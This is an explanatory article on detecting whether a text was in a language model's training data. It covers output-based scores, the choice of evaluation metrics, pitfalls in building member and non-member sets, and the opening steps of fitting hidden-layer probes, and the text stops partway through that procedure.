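# Probing a language model's hidden layers to detect whether it has seen a text

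## What it means for a model to have seen a text, and how detectors are scored

Membership inference is the task of deciding, from a trained model's behaviour or internals, whether a particular text was in its training data. With large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, the task tends to come up when someone has a text and wants to know whether an open-weight model was trained on it. Anyone can download such a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but the developer has not disclosed the training data. *RECALL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this nondisclosure to commercial reasons or to the sheer volume of data. The person therefore cannot look the text up and has to search the model for a trace of it.

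An author may want to know whether a developer used her novel without permission. The maintainers of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, need to know whether a high score reflects ability or earlier training on the answers. A regulator may want to check a developer's account of its data. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, thought it practically certain that undisclosed training sets contain copyrighted work, personal information and benchmark questions. Developers can search their own training data, so they audit their models to learn how much an outsider could infer from the released model, or whether an attempt to make it unlearn a text has worked.

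Which detectors people can use depends on their access to the model. A few detectors need only generated text. The one in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives the model the opening of a document, samples several continuations and measures how closely they resemble the real remainder. Most detectors need the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of the text, which some papers call black-box access and others grey-box. Probing needs white-box access, meaning the weights and internal activations as well as the outputs. Anyone who can run an open-weight model has white-box access, but for a closed model only the developer and those it gives access to have it.

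### What counts as a member

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A challenger draws a training set from some population of examples and trains a model on it. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to pick an example from the training set (a member) or draw a fresh one from the same population (a non-member). The adversary receives the example and access to the model, and must decide whether the example is a member. Both kinds of example must come from the same population, because if they differ in date or style, an adversary can win without using the model. Serious tests therefore include a blind baseline, a classifier that sees only the text. Membership is also relative to one model, so the same article can be a member for one release and a non-member for another.

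Testing whether a text was in the training data requires a rule for when two passages count as the same. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, note that most work uses n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens (words or fragments of words). They define a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram with the training data. If *n* is the full length of the text, only verbatim copies count, but if *n* is low, texts that merely share stock phrases count too. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured this overlap on the Pile, a public training corpus. On average, 76.9% of the 7-grams in a held-out GitHub file also appeared in the training portion, as did 41.0% of those in a held-out biomedical paper. Below, "member" means a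 text that was itself in the training data.

Memorisation is a stronger property than membership. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) call a string extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it as the most likely continuation. They selected 1,800 outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found 604 passages from its training data among them. Yet GPT-2's average error was only about 10% lower on training text than on unseen text, so having seen a text typically improved its predictions of that text only slightly. Most texts in the training data are probably not memorised.

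A model can also complete a text word for word when that text was not in its training data. Liu and colleagues trained a model, found sequences it could complete word for word, deleted those sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Many had near-duplicates or shorter overlaps left in the data, and others were predictable patterns such as counting. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, cut the figure to about 1%.

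A model can also learn a text's content from other sources. Given an invented street address in San Francisco, GPT-2 supplied a correct zip code, which it need not have learned from any single document. Similarly, a correct summary of a novel's plot may come from reviews of the novel.

Near-copies are harder to ignore, because for some purposes they do as much damage as the original. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words or code. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for about 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. No standard filter for removing test questions caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The group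 also fine-tuned models on data that included such duplicates at four per 10,000 items, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on questions that had no duplicate in the data. A detector that correctly labelled all of those questions non-members would falsely reassure the benchmark's maintainers.

Existing detectors do poorly on near-copies. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each member text with a random one. At thresholds where the loss score (defined below) wrongly flagged up to 10% of ordinary non-members, it flagged none of the altered texts. When they substituted words of similar meaning instead, it flagged about 2.5%. Shi and colleagues' detector performed almost as well after ChatGPT paraphrased their test texts. But their members and non-members came from different years, so the detector may have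 relied on clues to the year that paraphrasing doesn't remove.

### Where a trace could sit

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the usual design, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The neurons are the units inside the feed-forward block, and each has one output value per token. Both blocks add their results to a running sum, the residual stream. For the token at position *t*, layer ℓ computes

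$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{feed-forward}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

The vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, or activation, of that token at that layer. In the readout, which follows the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

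In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights so that it predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, typically going through each document about once. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set, often for several passes. Shi and colleagues found that detection gets harder when the training set is larger, the text appears fewer times, or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) is lower. Texts seen in pre-training are therefore harder to detect than texts seen in fine-tuning.

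Hidden states give a detector far more data than outputs do. For a 100-token text, an output-based detector has about 100 probabilities. A model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a common size, computes about 13 million activation values for the same text. Experiments are needed to show whether any of these values carry a trace of training.

### Probes, and information the model does not use

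A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input and predicts some property of the text. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. Fitting a probe leaves the model itself unchanged. For membership the simplest version is

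$$P(\text{member}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where *h* is a hidden state and the weights *w* and *b* are fitted on texts of known status. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, brought the method to this problem, on the assumption that a model represents texts from its training data differently from other texts.

A probe's accuracy measures how easily the probe can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer holds. Later layers of a network cannot contain more information about the input image than earlier ones, but when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the class of the picture, the error fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. Both contain the same information, but a person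 could not recognize the lion from the code in time to run away.

Nothing in a text records whether a developer trained on it, so a genuine trace of membership can only come from the weights, through the way that training on the text changed how the model processes it. But a probe will pick up anything that separates the example texts the model was trained on from those it wasn't, including subject or date. It can also fit noise, since each hidden state has thousands of numbers and there may be only a few hundred labelled texts. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) guard against fitting noise by refitting their probes on shuffled labels and checking that accuracy drops to chance.

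A model may not use everything a probe can decode from its hidden states. Dai and colleagues compare what a probe can decode at each layer with what the model's own readout can. They fit a probe to predict the next token from the hidden state and measure how far it beats a baseline based only on token frequency. Then they pass the same hidden state through the model's unembedding matrix, without fitting anything, and compare the result with the same baseline. Before any further training, the fitted probe beats the baseline from the early layers on. The model's own readout starts out worse than the baseline and catches up only in deeper layers, although part of the early gap arises because the early hidden states are not in the coordinates the unembedding matrix expects. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) isolates the readout in another way, by holding the final hidden state fixed and decoding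 it with the readout from a different point in training.

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers without much changing what probes find in its hidden states. In *Represented but misread* (2026), adding two thousand correctly labelled judgments of authorship to the fine-tuning data made the model's answers better on texts with similar cues and worse on texts without them, while the results of probes on the text itself changed little. For membership, this means the hidden states may hold a trace of a text that no output score picks up. Benchmark maintainers would most like to know whether the model's answers draw on the text, and a successful probe is not evidence that they do.

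### Scores computed from the output

The oldest score is the loss, the average surprise per token. For a text *x* of *N* tokens,

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all tokens before position *t*. Many papers report perplexity, $e^{L(x)}$, which ranks texts identically. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low value points to membership. It also points to text that is simply easy: Carlini and colleagues, in the GPT-2 study, found that endless repetition of one phrase scored as very likely. The other scores are attempts to correct for this.

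Min-K%, from Shi and colleagues, averages only the worst-predicted tokens, on the hypothesis that an unseen text contains a few words the model finds very improbable:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Here *S* is the K% of tokens with the lowest probability, and a higher (less negative) value suggests membership. They tried values of K from 10 to 50 and chose 20.

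As an example, a made-up sentence has ten words, each treated as one token. Model A did not train on it, but Model B did, and the only effect was on the two oddest words.

| Token | Probability, A | Log, A | Probability, B | Log, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| ferry | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| left | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Oban | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
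| at | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| dawn | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| with | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| nine | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| goats | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| aboard | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |

The log probabilities for A sum to −29.24, so the loss is 2.92. With K at 20, Min-K% averages the two lowest values, those for "goats" and "nine", which gives −5.41. For B, the loss is 2.44 and Min-K% is −3.45. The difference between A and B is about four times as large in Min-K% as in the loss. This larger difference helps only if Min-K% does not also vary four times as much as the loss across unseen texts.

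*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen texts made of common words for members. Min-K%++, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, proposed, compares each token with the alternatives the model had at that position:

$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

The terms $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its own probability. The score is the average of the lowest K% of the $z_t$. Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and the actual next token has probability 0.2. If the other nine share the rest equally, the actual token is the most likely one and *z* is 2.0. If another token has probability 0.7 and the remaining eight share 0.1, *z* is about −0.5. Plain Min-K% treats the two cases alike. However,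 Min-K%++ requires the full distribution over the vocabulary, which is usually unavailable for closed models.

Three further scores compare the loss with an outside estimate of how hard the text is:

$$\text{zlib}(x)=\frac{L(x)}{Z(x)},\qquad \text{reference}(x)=\frac{L(x)}{L_{\text{ref}}(x)},\qquad \text{neighbour}(x)=L(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\tilde{x}_i).$$

A low value on any of these scores suggests membership. $Z(x)$ is the size of the text in bits after compression with zlib, an ordinary file compressor. Carlini and colleagues used it on samples of equal length. When lengths vary, dividing the average loss by the total compressed size tends to give longer texts lower scores, so a tester should match lengths or use the summed loss. $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss under a second language model. The GPT-2 study divides by it, while Duan and colleagues subtract it. They report that choosing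 a good reference model is largely trial and error.

The neighbours $\tilde{x}_i$ are slightly altered copies of the text. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) made 100 per text by using BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to replace one word at a time. A member should be more probable than its neighbours, and an unseen text about equally probable.

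ReCaLL, a score from Xie and colleagues, divides a text's log-likelihood after a prefix of known non-members by its log-likelihood without the prefix. Members tend to have higher ratios than non-members.

### AUC, and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate

Every detector, including a probe, gives each text a score and flags it as a member if the score passes a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members wrongly flagged. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of members flagged when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

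The two measures can rank detectors differently. Suppose detectors A and B each score the same 100 members and 100 non-members and sort them into three bands.

| | A: members | A: non-members | B: members | B: non-members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top band | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle band | 45 | 49 | 64 | 34 |
| Bottom band | 45 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| AUC | 0.55 | | 0.65 | |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 10% | | 1% | |

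For B, the one member in the top band beats 99 non-members and ties with one, scoring 99.5. Each of the 64 members in the middle band beats 65 and ties with 34, scoring 82. Each of the 35 in the bottom band ties with 65, scoring 32.5. The total is 6,485 out of 10,000 pairs, so the AUC is about 0.65. B has the better AUC but is useless for accusing anyone, because its top band holds as many non-members as members.

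Carlini and colleagues (2021) show that this happens in practice. On an image classifier, the loss score classified membership correctly 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it marked most confidently as members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss it was always right, so the score could rule out membership but not establish it. Results were similar for a language model. When Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the loss score identified 1.06% of members at 1% FPR, which is about chance, and the neighbour score identified 2.32%.

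An author bringing a claim needs few false accusations, so the relevant measure is TPR at a low FPR. AUC is more useful for testing whether a model carries any signal of membership. Duan and colleagues found that, on pre-training data, scores based on a model's output mostly have an AUC below 0.6 when members and non-members come from the same source.

Results at a low FPR need many non-members to be reliable. With 100 non-members, the threshold for 1% FPR depends on a single text. WikiMIA, the collection of Wikipedia articles that Shi and colleagues built and many later papers use, started with 394 non-members, so a detector's result there at 1% FPR depends on the three or four that happen to score highest.

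## Finding texts whose status is known

Fitting a probe and testing it both require texts whose status is known, either as members of the model's training data or as non-members. For most open-weight models, nobody outside the developer has a list of members, so researchers make their own labels. Some split texts by date. Others use the held-out part of a published corpus, fine-tune the model on texts they choose, or use machine-rewritten copies of members as non-members. With any of these methods, the two groups can differ in something besides membership.

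A probe fitted on members from 2016 and non-members from 2023 can learn to recognise the year instead of membership. Output scores are less exposed to this problem because the loss is a fixed formula, so a difference in date affects it only if newer texts are harder or easier to predict.

### Splitting texts by date

Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA on the fact that a model cannot have trained on an article about an event that had not yet happened. The members are passages from Wikipedia event pages written before 2017, and the non-members come from pages written after the start of 2023. The set therefore suits any model trained between those dates, even if the tester knows nothing else about the training data. The non-member labels are secure, but the member labels rest on the assumption that the model trained on Wikipedia, which is reasonable because most developers use it.

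Liu and colleagues, who introduced probes to this problem, built ArxivMIA from 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers, 800 in computer science and 1,200 in mathematics. Half are members, taken from the arXiv portion of RedPajama, an open reproduction of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. The other half are non-members that date from 2024 or later. The group chose abstracts because websites copy them less often than Wikipedia text and because they are harder to memorise. This makes the test harder for a detector that responds to whether the model has seen a text, but it doesn't remove the difference in dates between the two halves. The newest member is at least ten months older than the oldest non-member.

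*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* introduced WikiMIA-2024-Hard, which pairs members and non-members on the same subject. Each member is the summary of a Wikipedia article as it stood at the end of 2016, and its non-member is the summary of the same article in 2024 or later. The two versions must differ by a minimum number of edits, and their lengths must be within 20% of each other. On LLaMA-65B, the loss score had an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA-24, which is built like the original WikiMIA but with a later cutoff, and 0.57 on the Hard set. Much of the apparent signal on WikiMIA-24 probably came from subject matter, although the Hard set is also difficult because each non-member shares wording with a member.

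The Hard set is still a date split, because the newer version can mention newer facts. Its labels also depend on the model having trained on the 2016 wording, and a developer who downloaded Wikipedia in 2020 would have trained on a version in between. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.457 for the loss score with Qwen2-7B on this set, which means the model predicted the supposed non-members slightly better. This could be because it trained on a later version, or because the newer text is better edited. Dai and colleagues use the same model and test set only as a robustness check, and rely mainly on a model they fine-tuned themselves.

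### Blind baselines

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, used three blind baselines, all deliberately crude.

Date detection relies on texts rarely mentioning specific future dates. The program extracts every date in a text by pattern matching and labels the text a member if the latest one falls before a threshold. It wrongly labels new articles about old events as members.

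A bag-of-words classifier uses only the words a text contains, not their order. Das and colleagues fitted one on 80% of the members and non-members and scored the remaining 20%, with ten-fold cross-validation on the small sets. The test texts must be held out because some combination of words will always separate the texts used for fitting.

Rare-word selection is designed to keep the false-positive rate low. For every run of one to five words, the program computes the share of members and the share of non-members that contain it. It picks runs in order, starting with the highest ratio of member share to non-member share, and flags any held-out text that contains one of them. If ten phrases each occur in 2% of members and 0.1% of non-members, and no text contains two of them, they catch 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

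Das and colleagues applied these methods to eight published test sets and compared the results with the best reported result for a detector with access to a model.

| Test set | Members and non-members | Measure | Best with a model | Blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia before 2017; after 2022 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books GPT-3 had memorised; books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
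| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia before March 2020; from August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers before July 2020; August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers before March 2023; March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | February 2023; March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions; captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
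| Project Gutenberg | Old books added before February 2019; added later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, date detection alone identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, more than any detector that used a model. The margins on some other datasets are tiny, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild two of the datasets because the originals were not public. The blind classifiers also learned from labelled examples, while most output scores use none, so their better results are not very surprising. The comparison is fairer for probes, which learn from the same kind of labels, and a probe that reaches an AUC of 0.9 on BookMIA has only matched a classifier that counts words.

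Several groups had tried to remove the date difference, with limited success. The Gutenberg set contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had changed the file extension in its prefaces from .htm to .html. Even without the prefaces, the blind method caught 16.6% of members at 1% FPR. In the month-against-month set, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's submission template. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the conference deadline was 8 March. For BookMIA, Das and colleagues tested whether their classifier was merely recognising authors. When no author appeared in both the fitting and the test texts, the AUC fell to 0.803, still far above chance.

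*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) independently reached the same conclusion. A bag-of-words classifier, run on six sets assembled after the models' release, often had a higher AUC than the published detectors. Duan and colleagues traced the effect of date to shared phrasing. On average, more than 30% of the 7-grams in held-out Wikipedia articles from the same period as the Pile also appeared in its training portion, compared with 13.9% for articles written from August 2023 on. Older phrases, names and facts recur in the training data, so an older article is more similar to that data whether or not the model trained on it.

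### Held-out parts of published corpora

A random split made before training avoids the date problem. The Pile has an official test set, and the Pythia models, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the rest. Duan and colleagues built the MIMIR benchmark from both portions. They took texts of more than 100 words from seven kinds of source, including Wikipedia, GitHub and biomedical papers, and cut them to at most 200 words.

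Because unseen texts share so many phrases with training texts, MIMIR comes in several versions, which filter the non-members by overlap. For a non-member *x* of *m* words and a training set *D*, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}_n(x)=\frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1}\mathbb{1}\{x_i\ldots x_{i+n-1}\text{ occurs in some text of } D\}.$$

A text's *n*-gram overlap is the share of its *n*-word runs that occur somewhere in the training data. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) lists three settings for non-members, the texts treated as unseen: they may share at most 20% of their 7-grams with the training set, less than 20% of their 13-grams, or less than 80% of their 13-grams. A 200-word text has 194 runs of seven words, so the strictest setting allows at most 38 of them to occur in the training data.

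The filter makes detection look much easier. Duan and colleagues report these AUCs for the loss score on the largest Pythia model:

| Source | All non-members | At most 20% shared 7-grams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.878 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| General web text | 0.516 | 0.574 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.787 |

The two columns use the same model and the same members. A typical held-out GitHub file shares far more than 20% of its 7-grams with the training data, probably because of standard code and licence notices. The filter removes such files and keeps unusual ones, which any model would find hard to predict. The members keep their standard code, so a method that only detects unusual text can appear to detect membership. Duan and colleagues warn that the filter departs from the standard definition of the task, and they do not recommend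 it for building benchmarks. Anyone reading a result "on MIMIR" needs to know which version was used.

Even simple deduplication can make members and non-members distinguishable if it treats the two groups differently. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus that contains two copies of a rare document. If both copies land in the training portion, deduplication removes one. If both land in the test portion, and the filter compares test texts only with training texts, both survive. Rare, repeated material is then more common among non-members. According to Wang and colleagues, a bag-of-words classifier has reached an AUC of 0.86 on some MIMIR splits. Deduplicating the whole corpus before splitting it avoids this problem, but nobody can do that for a model that has already been trained.

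Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the order of training. The developers of Pythia deduplicated and shuffled their data, then saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. For a checkpoint taken partway through the first pass over the data, the texts already used are members and the rest are non-members, and only the shuffle decided which were which. Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass. Four kinds of blind classifier had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split. None of the output scores they tried did significantly better than chance on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

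A blind result near 0.5 is reassuring only if the test set is large. For a score that guesses at random on *m* members and *n* non-members, the standard error of the AUC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}.$$

With 1,000 texts in each group, as here, that is 0.013. With 64 in each group it is 0.05, so the blind baseline could easily miss a difference large enough to explain a modest detection result.

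The checkpoint method works only for models whose developers have published the data, its order and the checkpoints. Its labels also hold only for the checkpoint, because the finished model went on to train on the non-members. Another option is DataComp-LM (DCLM), a collection of web text for comparing ways of selecting training data. Its creators drew smaller pools at random from 240 trillion tokens and trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on them, so the rest of the collection can supply non-members. Most of these models trained on a filtered version of their pool, so, as Das and colleagues point out, a tester must put the non-members through the same filter.

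For post-training data, which developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant, Yin and colleagues used two sources from the published mix behind Tülu 3, an open assistant model. Aya is a multilingual set of prompts and answers, and WildChat is a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. Examples that the developers kept are members, and examples from the same source that they left out are non-members. To limit differences in length, Yin and colleagues capped each turn at 1,024 tokens. However, the developers did not choose examples at random, so if they preferred certain languages or better answers, members and non-members differ in those respects. An older set for the first Tülu models is more vulnerable to this problem because its non-members come from whole datasets that the developers had tried and rejected. The loss score reached an AUC of 0.92 on that set with the 65-billion-parameter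 model, but each dataset has its own style, and a blind classifier might do as well.

### Injecting texts by fine-tuning

A tester can also create members by collecting texts that the model cannot have seen, splitting them at random, and fine-tuning the model on one half. The other half serves as non-members. Membership is then random, as in the formal definition of the task.

In *Was My Data Used for Training?*, Tan, Luan and colleagues built three sets for this purpose: WikiTection from Wikipedia, NewsTection from web-crawled news and other pages, and ArXivTection from arXiv. Each has 6,000 texts, all first published after the latest known training cutoff of the models tested. The researchers rejected date splits because of the blind-baseline results. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they suggest that an auditor could label texts by comparing their publication dates with the time of training,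 which would reintroduce the date problem.

Liu and colleagues use injection to label their probe's training examples, but test the probe on the date-split sets. They collect one or two hundred texts that resemble the disputed ones, label a random half as members, and fine-tune a copy of the model, the proxy model, on that half for two passes. Some of the texts are newer than the model, and others were written by ChatGPT. Including machine-written text does no harm here because the random split spreads it evenly between members and non-members.

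Fine-tuning alone does not make members and non-members comparable. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using 2021 to 2024 as members and 2025 as non-members. The model did see the member problems, but the groups still differ by year. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, and each test used 16 members and 16 non-members, for which the formula above gives a standard error of 0.10. Yin and colleagues split Olympia Math, another set of competition problems, at random. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026), a study of models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, has a more careful design. For each of three sources, it uses four separate groups of members and non-members. No document appears in more than one group, so a classifier fitted on one group cannot do better on another by recognising documents. The study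 also checks that members and non-members cannot easily be told apart by their wording.

The remaining problem is that texts are easier to detect after fine-tuning than after pre-training. Injected texts are also the last thing the model learned, whereas the model may have trained for months on other material after seeing a pre-training text. A probe that detects injected texts can therefore detect recent, concentrated training, but it may still miss an ordinary pre-training text.

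Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, come closest to injection under realistic conditions. They re-ran an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. This stage follows the main pre-training and covers 50 billion tokens. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, matched on source, length and how difficult the text was for the model beforehand. They then inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. They also searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the published training data for passages of 40 words or more shared with the documents meant to be new, and replaced 156 candidates. Each inserted document starts at the beginning of a training window, which they acknowledge makes detection easier than it would be in ordinary training.

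The group compared its model with the institute's own run of the same stage, which used the same data in the same order but without the insertions. Even arXiv papers that the group never inserted became more probable, by 0.042 nats per token (nats are units of natural-log probability), because training on some arXiv papers had made the model better at arXiv papers in general. Being inserted added only another 0.023. Comparing inserted papers with news articles that the training left unaffected would have made the effect of membership look almost three times as large as it was. Inserted members therefore need non-members from the same source, however random the rest of the design is.

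The number of exposures also matters. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times, and the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of insertions. Using the comparison run as a reference, they needed between four and eight exposures to catch most members at a 1% false positive rate. A tester who fine-tunes for several passes should at least repeat the experiment with a single pass.

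### Machine-rewritten copies as non-members

*Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2025) presents a benchmark, CCNewsPDD, whose members and non-members come from the same month. It starts with news articles from August 2017 in CC-News, a public collection. Half of the articles stay unchanged and serve as members. The other half are transformed in one of three ways and serve as non-members: a translation program turns the text into French and back into English, the model BERT replaces a random 15% of the tokens, or the model BART rewrites the whole text. The benchmark has 1,200 examples averaging 309 tokens.

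This removes the date difference, but if the model trained on the original articles, the non-members are near-copies of members, which some audits ought to flag. The member labels also need checking for each model. Tang and colleagues state that CC-News was in the training data of both their target models, OPT and Pythia, yet Pythia trained on the Pile, which has no component of that name.

The larger problem is that a person wrote every member and a machine had a hand in every non-member. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested what such a difference does to output scores. Their target was GPT-Neo 2.7B, another model trained on the Pile, and they began with human-written members and non-members from MIMIR. They then gave the first 30 tokens of each non-member to a language model, had it continue to at most 200 tokens, and used the continuations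 as non-members instead. These are the AUCs on Wikipedia text:

| Who wrote the non-members | Loss | Min-K%++ | zlib |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.657 | 0.637 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (the target) | 0.238 | 0.024 | 0.687 |
| Pythia | 0.309 | 0.116 | 0.799 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.431 | 0.269 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.126 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.262 | 0.650 |

An AUC of 0.024 means that Min-K%++ gave almost every machine-written text a higher membership score than almost every genuine member. Language models choose probable words, and probable words raise membership scores. It made little difference that another model wrote the texts. Naseh and Mireshghallah regard zlib as more robust because its AUC stays above 0.5, but its rise from 0.623 to 0.958 is just as suspicious. The members were the same in both tests, so the gain must come from the new non-members.

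This danger is harder to see with a probe. An output score has a fixed direction, so if it ranks machine-written non-members above real training text, its AUC drops below 0.5 and the tester notices. A probe learns its direction from the labels. If every non-member is machine-written, it can learn that machine-written means non-member and reach an AUC near 1. Tang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.997 for their neuron-based detector with OPT-6.7B on CCNewsPDD. The benchmark alone can't show whether that figure reflects membership, signs of rewriting, or both.

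Naseh and Mireshghallah tested continuations, so their warning about translated and paraphrased text is an extrapolation. The LAION-MI result supports it for translation. The non-members there were captions machine-translated into English, and some members could be identified by individual characters. For example, a non-breaking space, which the translation program could not produce, occurred in 0.3% of members and in no non-members. A blind classifier on each version of CCNewsPDD would show how much the rewriting reveals about membership. It would be better to rewrite all the texts, fine-tune the model on a random half of the rewrites, and test on both halves.

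### Choosing a source

| Source of labels | What else may differ | Check before fitting a probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date split | Events, vocabulary, citations, page format | Date detection and bag of words; compare n-gram overlap with the training period |
| Held-out part of a corpus | Filtering or deduplication of one side; the developers' selection | Use the unfiltered version or a checkpoint split; apply the same filters to both sides |
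| Injection by fine-tuning | Recency and number of exposures; date or source, if the split is not random | Randomise within one source; repeat with a single exposure |
| Machine-rewritten copies | Human or machine authorship; non-members that nearly copy members | Blind classifier on original against rewritten text; rewrite both sides |

An author who suspects that a model was trained on her novel should start with injection, using passages by similar writers published after the model's release. She should then test the resulting probe on pre-training data of known status, for which Pythia or OLMo checkpoints are the best available source. Because these are different models from the one she suspects, success on them shows only that the method can work. A date split cannot support her claim by itself, since her book is older than the model and a probe that detects age would flag it whether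 or not the model had trained on it.

Benchmark maintainers are in a better position if they can write new questions of the same kind, because they can then fine-tune a model on a random half of them, mixed into a large amount of other data. Yin and colleagues made the leaked problems 10% of the mix, far above the natural rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for near-duplicates, so a lower share would be more informative. For an audit of published post-training data, the examples that the developers left out are convenient non-members if a blind classifier cannot tell them from the examples that were kept.

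Only a model's developer can set aside a random part of the data before training begins. This takes almost no effort, and a regulator who wants auditable models could reasonably ask for it.

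## Training a probe on the hidden state of a single layer

The simplest membership probe reads one vector per text from one layer of the model. Two published designs work this way, and they differ mainly in where the labels come from. Liu and colleagues assume that the tester knows no members and has to create some by fine-tuning. Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, start from a list of known members and fit a probe at every layer. A tester can follow the same basic procedure in either case:

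1. Divide the labelled texts into three parts, for fitting the probe, choosing its settings and running the final test. Keep passages from the same document in the same part.
2. Cut the texts to similar lengths. If you use a prompt template, put every text into the same one.
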